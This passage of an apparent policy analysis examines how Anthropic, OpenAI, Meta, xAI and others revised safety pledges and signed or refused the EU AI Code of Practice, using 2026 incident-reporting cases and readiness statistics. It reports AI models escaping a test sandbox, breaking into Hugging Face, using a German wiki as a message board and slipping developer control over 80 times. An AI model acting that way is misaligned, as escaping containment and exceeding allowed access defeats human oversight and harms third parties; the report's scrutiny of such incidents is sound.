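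Anthropic signed the full Code, which bars signatories from proceeding when risks are unacceptable and makes no exception for competition. When Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise, the corresponding commitment in the Code therefore still applied to its models on the EU market, although Anthropic continues to judge which risks are acceptable.

### A promise that Anthropic paid to keep

Under its original policy, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for models that might significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It put these safeguards in place in May 2025, although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold and could have used that doubt as a reason to wait.

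To keep the promise, Anthropic had to build classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It also restricted who could use the model without these filters and tightened security for the model's weights. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky emphasised how much effort this took. But Anthropic calls the cost "reasonable" and does not say that the work delayed a release. Anthropic's conduct is good evidence that it will accept a moderate cost, but weak evidence about what it would do if a safeguard threatened its market position.

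Anthropic also narrowed the promise that month. On 14 May it changed the ASL-3 security standard to exempt all sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to protect the model weights against. The earlier version had explicitly exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's changelog gave the reason that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. This is plausible, but Anthropic kept a narrower promise than the one in force at the start of the month.

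The Code, published two months later, also covers both misuse and theft, and would have required Anthropic to justify its choice of attackers to the AI Office.

OpenAI gave up something different when it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted material online. It disclosed the pause in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* does not give the length of the pause, so it is hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up.

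### Telling a revision from a retreat

Safety frameworks have to change as companies learn more, so a change alone is not evidence of bad faith. Four questions help distinguish a justified revision from a retreat. Did the company give a reason? Did it have new evidence? Did it record the change so that others could compare the two versions? And does the new text still rule out anything the company might want to do?

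| Change | Reason given | New evidence | Public record | What the new text still rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full assessments every six months, not three | Rushed tests were worse | Its first year of using the policy | Changelog and a list of its own lapses | Going past the new interval without an assessment |
| OpenAI, April 2025: exception for risky rivals | Rivals might release dangerous systems | None; the clause anticipates a future event | Announcement, which one critic called incomplete | Using the exception without announcing it |
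| OpenAI, February 2026: narrower reading of its cyber rule | The wording was ambiguous | Indirect tests of autonomy | A note in the model's safety report | Releasing a highly autonomous, high cyber-risk model without the safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026: end of the promise to pause | Pausing alone could help less careful rivals | Unclear test results and slow government action | Long explanation and an archive of old versions | Dropping its existing weapons safeguards, and racing ahead in two narrow situations |

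Anthropic's 2024 policy change is the best example of a justified revision. Anthropic (2026) says on its website that it fell short of its first policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests did not use basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. It concluded that a longer interval between rounds of tests would allow better testing. The new rule was easier to follow, but an outsider could still detect a violation.

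A company has reason to change a safeguard if it has evidence that a test does not work or that a danger is smaller than expected. Evidence of fiercer competition shows only that the promise has become harder to keep, which is when outsiders most need it. Anthropic cited both kinds of evidence in 2026. Its difficulty in measuring biological risk was a reason to rewrite its thresholds but not to drop its promise to pause, because uncertainty about a danger is not evidence that the danger has fallen.

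Anthropic would answer that pausing could make the world less safe, as well as hurt its own business, if a less careful company took the lead. That could be true, but outsiders cannot easily test it, and any company that wanted to escape a promise could make the same argument. Anthropic itself writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy because of a forecast.

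A reader can answer the last question by applying the old and new texts to the same case. Suppose a model can significantly help novices make a biological weapon, testers keep getting round its safeguards, and rivals are two months behind. The old policy would have required Anthropic to hold the model back, unless it used the exception for rivals.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises a delay only when Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, or when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk and it cannot yet match them. A "highly capable" model is one that could replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams. The model in the example may fall well short of that, so neither promise would apply. Anthropic must still maintain safeguards at least as strong as its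 current ones and would "strongly consider" pausing, but it could release the model.

The new policy contains other promises that outsiders can check. Anthropic will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including its reasons for going ahead, and will commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. Williams and Freund consider the reports valuable because they also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. These measures would help the public find out if Anthropic had accepted a serious risk, but the old promise was meant to stop it from accepting one.

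Timing can help settle a doubtful case. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to publish a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed both the threshold and that requirement. Anthropic had already published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do even if the model stayed below the threshold, so it was not avoiding scrutiny altogether. But it withdrew the stronger requirement just as that requirement seemed about to apply.

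By these tests, version 3.0 is a retreat from the promise to pause, though an unusually open one. OpenAI's reading of its cyber rule is harder to classify because OpenAI didn't change the framework's text and explained the reading only in a safety report. Someone who read only the framework would not have known how OpenAI applied the rule.

### The 2026 incidents as a test of reporting

Reporting a failure exposes a company to investigation and bad press. In 2026, AI models entered or misused outside systems during tests and internal work, which tested whether companies would report such failures. By signing the Code, OpenAI had promised to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Article 55 of the Act separately requires a report "without undue delay", and the Commission has said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident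 reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Incident involving OpenAI's models | When it happened | How the public learned of it | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible | Yes |
| Use of a German wiki as a message board | 11 May to 2 July 2026 | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
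| Activity on RubyGems, a software registry | May 2026 | Outside researchers disclosed it in September | None by 18 September |

In all three cases, somebody outside OpenAI made the activity public first. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, KQED reports. A letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company did not notice for a week. The Code's reporting period starts only when a company learns of its model's involvement, so a company with poor monitoring could report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline.

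News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* takes the Commission to have confirmed that it did. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later, says that it did not. The spokesperson quoted in EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* confirms that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but does not specify which incident it covered, so it might be the Hugging Face report. The Commission also declined to give the report's date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay.

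OpenAI reported the most serious case even though it had a possible argument for staying silent. The Act's reporting duty applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. The argument was incomplete because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

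The other two cases are less reassuring. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company spoke publicly. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI said its agents had performed harmless tasks and collected public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The Code's reporting deadlines depend on defined kinds of harm, so there is no clear deadline when a model does something alarming but causes no measurable damage. If OpenAI's account is right, it may not have had to report anything.

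California's SB 53 would not have filled this gap. According to KQED, it requires companies to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore did more than California required when it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In August it called for a stronger version of SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors. Supporting a law commits a company to little until the law passes, so OpenAI's disclosures are better evidence of its intentions.

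Anthropic also disclosed hacking incidents during its own security tests, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted in early August. The number of incidents companies disclose is a poor basis for comparing them. When KQED published its article, no other leading developer had announced a similar escape, but it was unclear whether the others had better controls or had not disclosed their incidents.

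The break-in also raised doubts about another of OpenAI's promises. Under its framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it continues developing a model with "Critical" cyber abilities. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model appeared to meet that definition. The charge is plausible but unproven, because breaking into one company does not necessarily show everything the definition requires. It is also hard to say what OpenAI should have done, because the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, according to the commentary on its 2025 framework.

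On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state also argues that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, and said it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

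According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). These were not 80 cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. California also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, either of which could cost the company far more.

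## What a signature says about readiness

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the whole Code before the 2026 disputes over their safety policies, so signing does not guarantee good conduct. Signing could still be evidence of readiness, meaning that a company already has the tests, safeguards and staff the Code requires, or could have them soon. That depends on whether unready companies are less likely to sign than ready ones.

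### Which companies have signed

The European Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026, including eight of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments.

| Position on the Code | Companies that made the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
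| Not signed | 01.AI, G42, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, MiniMax, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

All eight full signatories in the table have their headquarters in North America or Europe. None of the seven companies from Asia or the Middle East that made the Seoul commitments has signed the Code. Whether a company signs may therefore depend as much on where it does business as on how careful it is.

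A missing signature is a refusal only if the company has a reason to sign. A company that offers no general-purpose model in the EU has no duties that the Code could help it meet, and one without a systemic-risk model has little use for the safety chapter. Of the 11 companies that have not signed, only Meta has clearly refused.

Six others (01.AI, G42, MiniMax, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) have published models that anyone can download. The Commission's guidelines count this as placing a model on the EU market, so these companies probably have at least the basic duties and have chosen not to sign. It is harder to say whether they need the safety chapter, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used.

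The remaining four are difficult to classify. Naver builds mainly for Korean users, and Inflection and Magic are small companies. Samsung sells phones throughout Europe, and a company that builds its own general-purpose model into a product it sells there can count as a provider. But Samsung's models may be far too small to pose systemic risk. Counting all 11 companies as refusals would overstate the resistance to the Code.

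### Why Meta refused

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to the Code months before it was finished. In February 2025 he called its rules "unworkable" and said Meta would not sign the draft as it stood, according to Euronews (2025). On 18 July, eight days after the final version appeared, he announced that Meta would not sign it. In his statement, reproduced by the law firm UGGC Avocats (2025), he argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act, and that it would hold back both advanced AI in Europe and the European companies building on it. He added that more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause the rules.

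The complaint about legal uncertainty is the weakest, because the Act is even vaguer than the Code, where words such as "appropriate" leave signatories unsure what is required. Meta must also now persuade officials that its own method of complying is adequate. Kaplan's second reason, that the Code goes beyond the Act, is stronger, because safety frameworks, Model Reports and outside testing come from the Code and not from Article 55.

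The Commission replied with a warning that companies outside the Code might face more scrutiny, according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. Meta has reason to take this seriously. By one estimate, it used about 5 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 4, five times the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Llama 4 has until August 2027 to comply because it came out before August 2025, but Meta's newer Muse models have no such delay if Meta offers them in the EU. At least one is probably available there, because the Dutch company Nebius hosts Muse Spark Open, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

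Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that companies were using the threat of not signing to bargain for a weaker text. They could do this because some officials measured the Code's success by the number of big companies that signed. Nemitz and Oueslati said Meta had made up its mind before the text was final, but this overstates what Meta's Kaplan said in February, when he rejected only the draft at the time. The final version gave companies more freedom on outside testing and the protection of model weights, and Meta still refused to sign. Either the changes were too small or Meta's objection was not really about particular measures.

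Nemitz and Oueslati also suggest that American companies that declined to sign did so to show support for their government, which opposed European digital rules. That cannot be the whole explanation, since six American companies that made the Seoul commitments signed in full. Meta was also slow to cooperate with the US government. In June 2026 it was the only major developer that had not voluntarily given the government its models for review, although it said it hoped to agree soon (Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*).

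Meta declined to sign the Commission's AI Pact, an earlier pledge to adopt some of the Act's duties early, which about 100 other companies signed (European Audiovisual Observatory's *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*). But in July 2026 it agreed to sign the separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, a subject where it already had systems in place. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, explains that Meta had been working on identifying and labelling such content since February 2024.

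### Why xAI signed one chapter

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an over-reach, according to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The Commission accepted this, leaving xAI to meet its other duties without the Code's help.

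A partial signature can reveal more about a company's preferences than a full one. xAI's decision not to sign the copyright and transparency chapters shows that it expected their burdens to outweigh their benefits. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret because it rejected all three chapters, and Kaplan did not say in his statement which measures were unacceptable.

xAI's signature on the safety chapter does not show that the company was ready to follow it. When xAI signed, its safety framework was months overdue, and the company broke the framework's limit on dishonesty about a week after publishing it. xAI may have signed the safety chapter because it expected it to be less burdensome than the copyright chapter, which could affect the data it needs to train every model.

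### Can a refusal be more candid than a signature?

Meta at least told the public not to expect it to follow the Code. A company that signs without intending to comply misleads the public, and a customer who relies on its signature may be worse off than one who knew there was no promise.

Several signatories also had reservations. Google signed while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences (The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Mistral signed although it had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, a request the Commission rejected (The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). These signatures show that the companies considered signing worthwhile, but not that they agreed with the Code or were ready for it.

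Kaplan was candid about the Code, but he did not say whether Meta would use outside testers, set measurable risk tiers or hold back a model with unacceptable risks. A refusal to sign would be more useful if the company also published an analysis of where its own measures differ from the Code's. The public could learn more from that than from most signatures, because signatories do not have to publish anything comparable.

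A company can also refuse to sign as a negotiating tactic, as Nemitz and Oueslati suspected. Its refusal would then be weak evidence of what it was able or willing to do.

### Why careful companies might sign anyway

If careful companies sign because they already do most of what the Code requires (which researchers call selection), signatories will look safer than non-signatories even if signing changes nothing.

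Some of the evidence fits this explanation. OpenAI's safety framework dated from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), so both existed before the Code was published in July. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched the Code's safety measures to existing industry practices in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. For a company that already had a framework and a testing team, signing mostly meant adding to existing work.

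Meta issued a new version of its framework on 14 July 2025, four days after the Code appeared and four days before Kaplan refused to sign it. That framework contains capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment. Cohere's framework lacks these, but Cohere signed in full. Having the right documents therefore made signing easier but did not determine which companies signed.

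Researchers could try to separate the effect of signing from selection by comparing Google and OpenAI with Meta, which did not sign but is also a large American developer subject to the AI Act and California's SB 53. The early evidence does not suggest that signing makes a difference. Three signatories, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and so has Meta. OpenAI did so before it signed the Code, but Anthropic did so afterwards. With only one company for comparison, however, researchers could easily miss a real effect, particularly if it appeared in Model Reports that only the AI Office can read.

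In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This outline can help readers find the relevant practices. To show whether signing changed those practices or OpenAI signed because it already had them, the company would also have to give the date each practice began and explain whether OpenAI would have adopted it without signing.

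### How far should a signature move an estimate?

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are ready to follow the Code. An outsider who hasn't seen the list of signatories should therefore give any one company a 50% chance of being ready. If 90 of the ready companies sign, how much a signature should change that estimate depends on how many of the 100 unready companies also sign.

| Unready companies that sign | Chance that a signatory is ready | Chance that a non-signatory is ready |
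|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 90 of 110, or 82% | 10 of 90, or 11% |
| 60 of 100 | 90 of 150, or 60% | 10 of 50, or 20% |
| 90 of 100 | 90 of 180, or 50% | 10 of 20, or 50% |

A signature raises the estimated probability that a company is ready from 50% to only 60% if 60% of unready companies sign, but to 82% if 20% do. If ready and unready companies are equally likely to sign, a signature provides no evidence of readiness.

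The same calculation works with any starting estimate. After a company signs, the odds that it is ready equal the starting odds multiplied by the share of ready companies that sign, divided by the share of unready companies that sign. A starting estimate of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so a signature raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. For a company with a poor record, the starting estimate might be 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a signature would raise it to only about 27%.

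Persuading more ready companies to sign hardly makes a signature more informative. If all 100 ready companies signed, along with 60 unready ones, the estimated chance that a signer is ready would be 62.5% instead of 60%. Keeping unready companies out makes a much bigger difference. Officials who treat a long list of signers as a success may therefore make each signature less informative.

A refusal to sign can be weaker evidence of unreadiness than the last column of the table suggests, because those figures assume that ready companies nearly always sign. If half of the ready companies stayed out because of politics or copyright, and 30% of unready companies signed, a signatory would have about a 63% chance of being ready and a non-signatory about 42%. Meta's refusal should lower an outsider's estimate somewhat, but not to 11%.

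### Do signatures separate the ready from the unready?

Nobody outside the AI Office can observe readiness directly. A rough substitute is whether a company had published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. By METR's count in December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had done so, and six of those 12 (50%) signed the Code in full. Of the eight without a suitable framework, only IBM and Mistral (25%) signed in full. On these figures, companies with a framework were twice as likely to sign, so learning that a company had signed in full would raise a 50% estimate that it had a framework to 67%.

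But this difference comes from geography. Most of the companies in Asia and the Middle East had no framework, and none of them signed. Among the 13 companies based in North America or Europe, six of the ten with a framework signed in full, as did two of the three without one. These groups are very small, so one more signature could change the percentages considerably. Still, the figures give no good reason to think that signatories were readier than other companies in the regions where most signatories are based.

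Framework quality leads to a similar conclusion. In SaferAI's grading (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), Anthropic scored highest and Cohere lowest, and both signed in full. The six full signatories with a graded framework average about 22%, compared with 16% for the five non-signatories. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the signatories' average also falls to 16%, so the signature adds little to what a reader could learn from those two companies' frameworks.

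Cohere's low score does not prove that it signed in bad faith, because it may have no model with systemic risk. The same signature can mean a lot of work for one company and almost none for another.

### Making it harder for unready companies to sign

The European Commission's first-year leniency towards signatories gave unready companies a particular reason to join when the Code opened for signature. They could gain a year of cooperation, which companies that already complied had little need for. The offer probably encouraged companies to start work, but it also made signatures from 2025 weaker evidence of readiness.

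Staying on the list after August 2026 is somewhat better evidence of readiness, since the leniency has ended and a signatory can leave at any time. The European Commission's list had 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September, eight had left, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one company, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The Commission gave no reasons for the departures. Some companies may have found the duties too heavy or realised that they did not develop a general-purpose model. None of the large developers left, perhaps because they were ready or because leaving would have attracted attention just as enforcement began.

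A check before signing would better separate companies that are ready from those that are not. Suppose that signing is worth €5 million to a company and that an outside auditor must first confirm that it has a working safety framework. The audit costs a ready company €1 million, while an unready one must spend €10 million on staff and tests before it can pass. The ready company signs, but the unready one signs only if becoming ready has enough other benefits to justify the expense. In both cases, a signature is better evidence of readiness than it would be without the audit.

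The check would need to examine work that an unready company could not easily fake. A lawyer could draft a framework in a few weeks, so asking only for a document would not help much. The auditor could instead look at results from a recent model, interview the testers and confirm that the company had applied its own thresholds. The Code already gives outside evaluators a role in testing models, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out, but they assess a particular model's risks after the company has signed, and nobody checks the company's systems before then.

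The AI Office could also publish the reason whenever a signatory leaves or stops following the Code. At present, a company that disappears from the list may have had serious failings, or it may be a small business that signed by mistake. If customers could tell the difference, unready companies would have more to lose by signing.

The Code is supposed to help companies comply, including those that still have much to learn, but an entry check would exclude some of them. The Commission could avoid this by letting any provider use the Code and separately listing those whose systems have passed an audit.

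### What happened when a disinformation code gained legal force

The EU has already made one voluntary code part of a system of legal supervision. Large online platforms adopted a code of practice on disinformation in 2018 and a stronger version in 2022. Twitter, now X, withdrew in May 2023, about three months before the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to the largest platforms. Its withdrawal was a useful warning about its intentions, but the DSA still applied to it, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the law's transparency rules.

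Companies that stayed could choose which commitments to accept, and the list of participants did not show that several accepted fewer as legal supervision approached. Google, for example, told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube. Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy organisation, found in *Big Tech is Backing Out of Commitments Countering Disinformation* (2025) that the platforms had cut the measures they accepted by almost a third.

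The Commission endorsed the code under the DSA in February 2025, at the participants' request, with effect from 1 July. The largest platforms must now report every six months and be independently audited every year, and regulators use the code as a benchmark for judging whether platforms meet the DSA's duty to reduce systemic risks (European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026)). Meta takes part for Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, which is further evidence that it will accept a code linked to European law when the terms suit it.

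The first reports under the new system appeared in March 2026. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) notes that they do not prove compliance and that the Commission's announcement did not judge whether the platforms had done enough. The audits will therefore matter more than the reports.

This history is consistent with the idea that companies promise less when breaking a promise has worse consequences. That can benefit the public, because a short list of audited commitments may be more reliable than a long list of unaudited ones. The AI Code does not let a signatory reject individual measures in this way, but a signatory could do something similar by weakening its safety framework while remaining a signatory. The AI Code also has no general requirement for a yearly independent audit.

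### Lessons from the chemical industry

American chemical companies set up their Responsible Care programme in 1988, after the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to adopt its codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In the early years, nobody outside the companies certified that they followed the codes, and the association did not expel members for failing to follow them.

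King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared pollution by members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with that of other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, probably because they had more to gain from a better reputation. After joining, members did not improve faster than other companies, and some results suggest they improved more slowly.

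A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), tried to separate the programme's effect from the differences between companies that joined and those that did not. Using data from 1988 to 2001, it estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. One possible explanation is that membership protected companies from outside pressure to cut pollution.

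If unready companies are more likely to sign than ready ones, a signature is evidence that a company is unready. Suppose that 80 of 100 unready companies sign but only 60 of 100 ready ones do. A signatory then has a 43% chance of being ready, less than the 50% an outsider would have assumed without knowing who signed. There is no evidence that the Code has attracted mainly careless companies, but it does give them a reason to sign, since the AI Office promises signatories more trust.

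*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared Responsible Care with programmes in other industries. The forestry programme, whose trade association expelled members for failing to comply, attracted cleaner companies. This supports the view that the threat of expulsion discourages companies from joining if they expect not to comply. The AI Office has no equivalent public procedure for removing a signatory.

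Responsible Care was more successful at preventing accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced accidents by about two thirds. An explosion harms the company's own plant and staff, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours, so companies had a stronger interest in following the rules on accidents. AI companies similarly have a strong commercial interest in protecting their model weights from theft, and a weaker one in preventing harm to people who are not their customers.

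From 2005, the trade association required outside auditors to certify members' management systems. The two pollution studies use earlier data, so their poor results are not evidence against certification. But the auditors mainly check whether a company has procedures and follows them, so a plant's management system can be certified while its emissions remain high. An audit of an AI company's safety framework would have the same weakness if the auditor accepted the company's own risk thresholds without checking whether they were strict enough.
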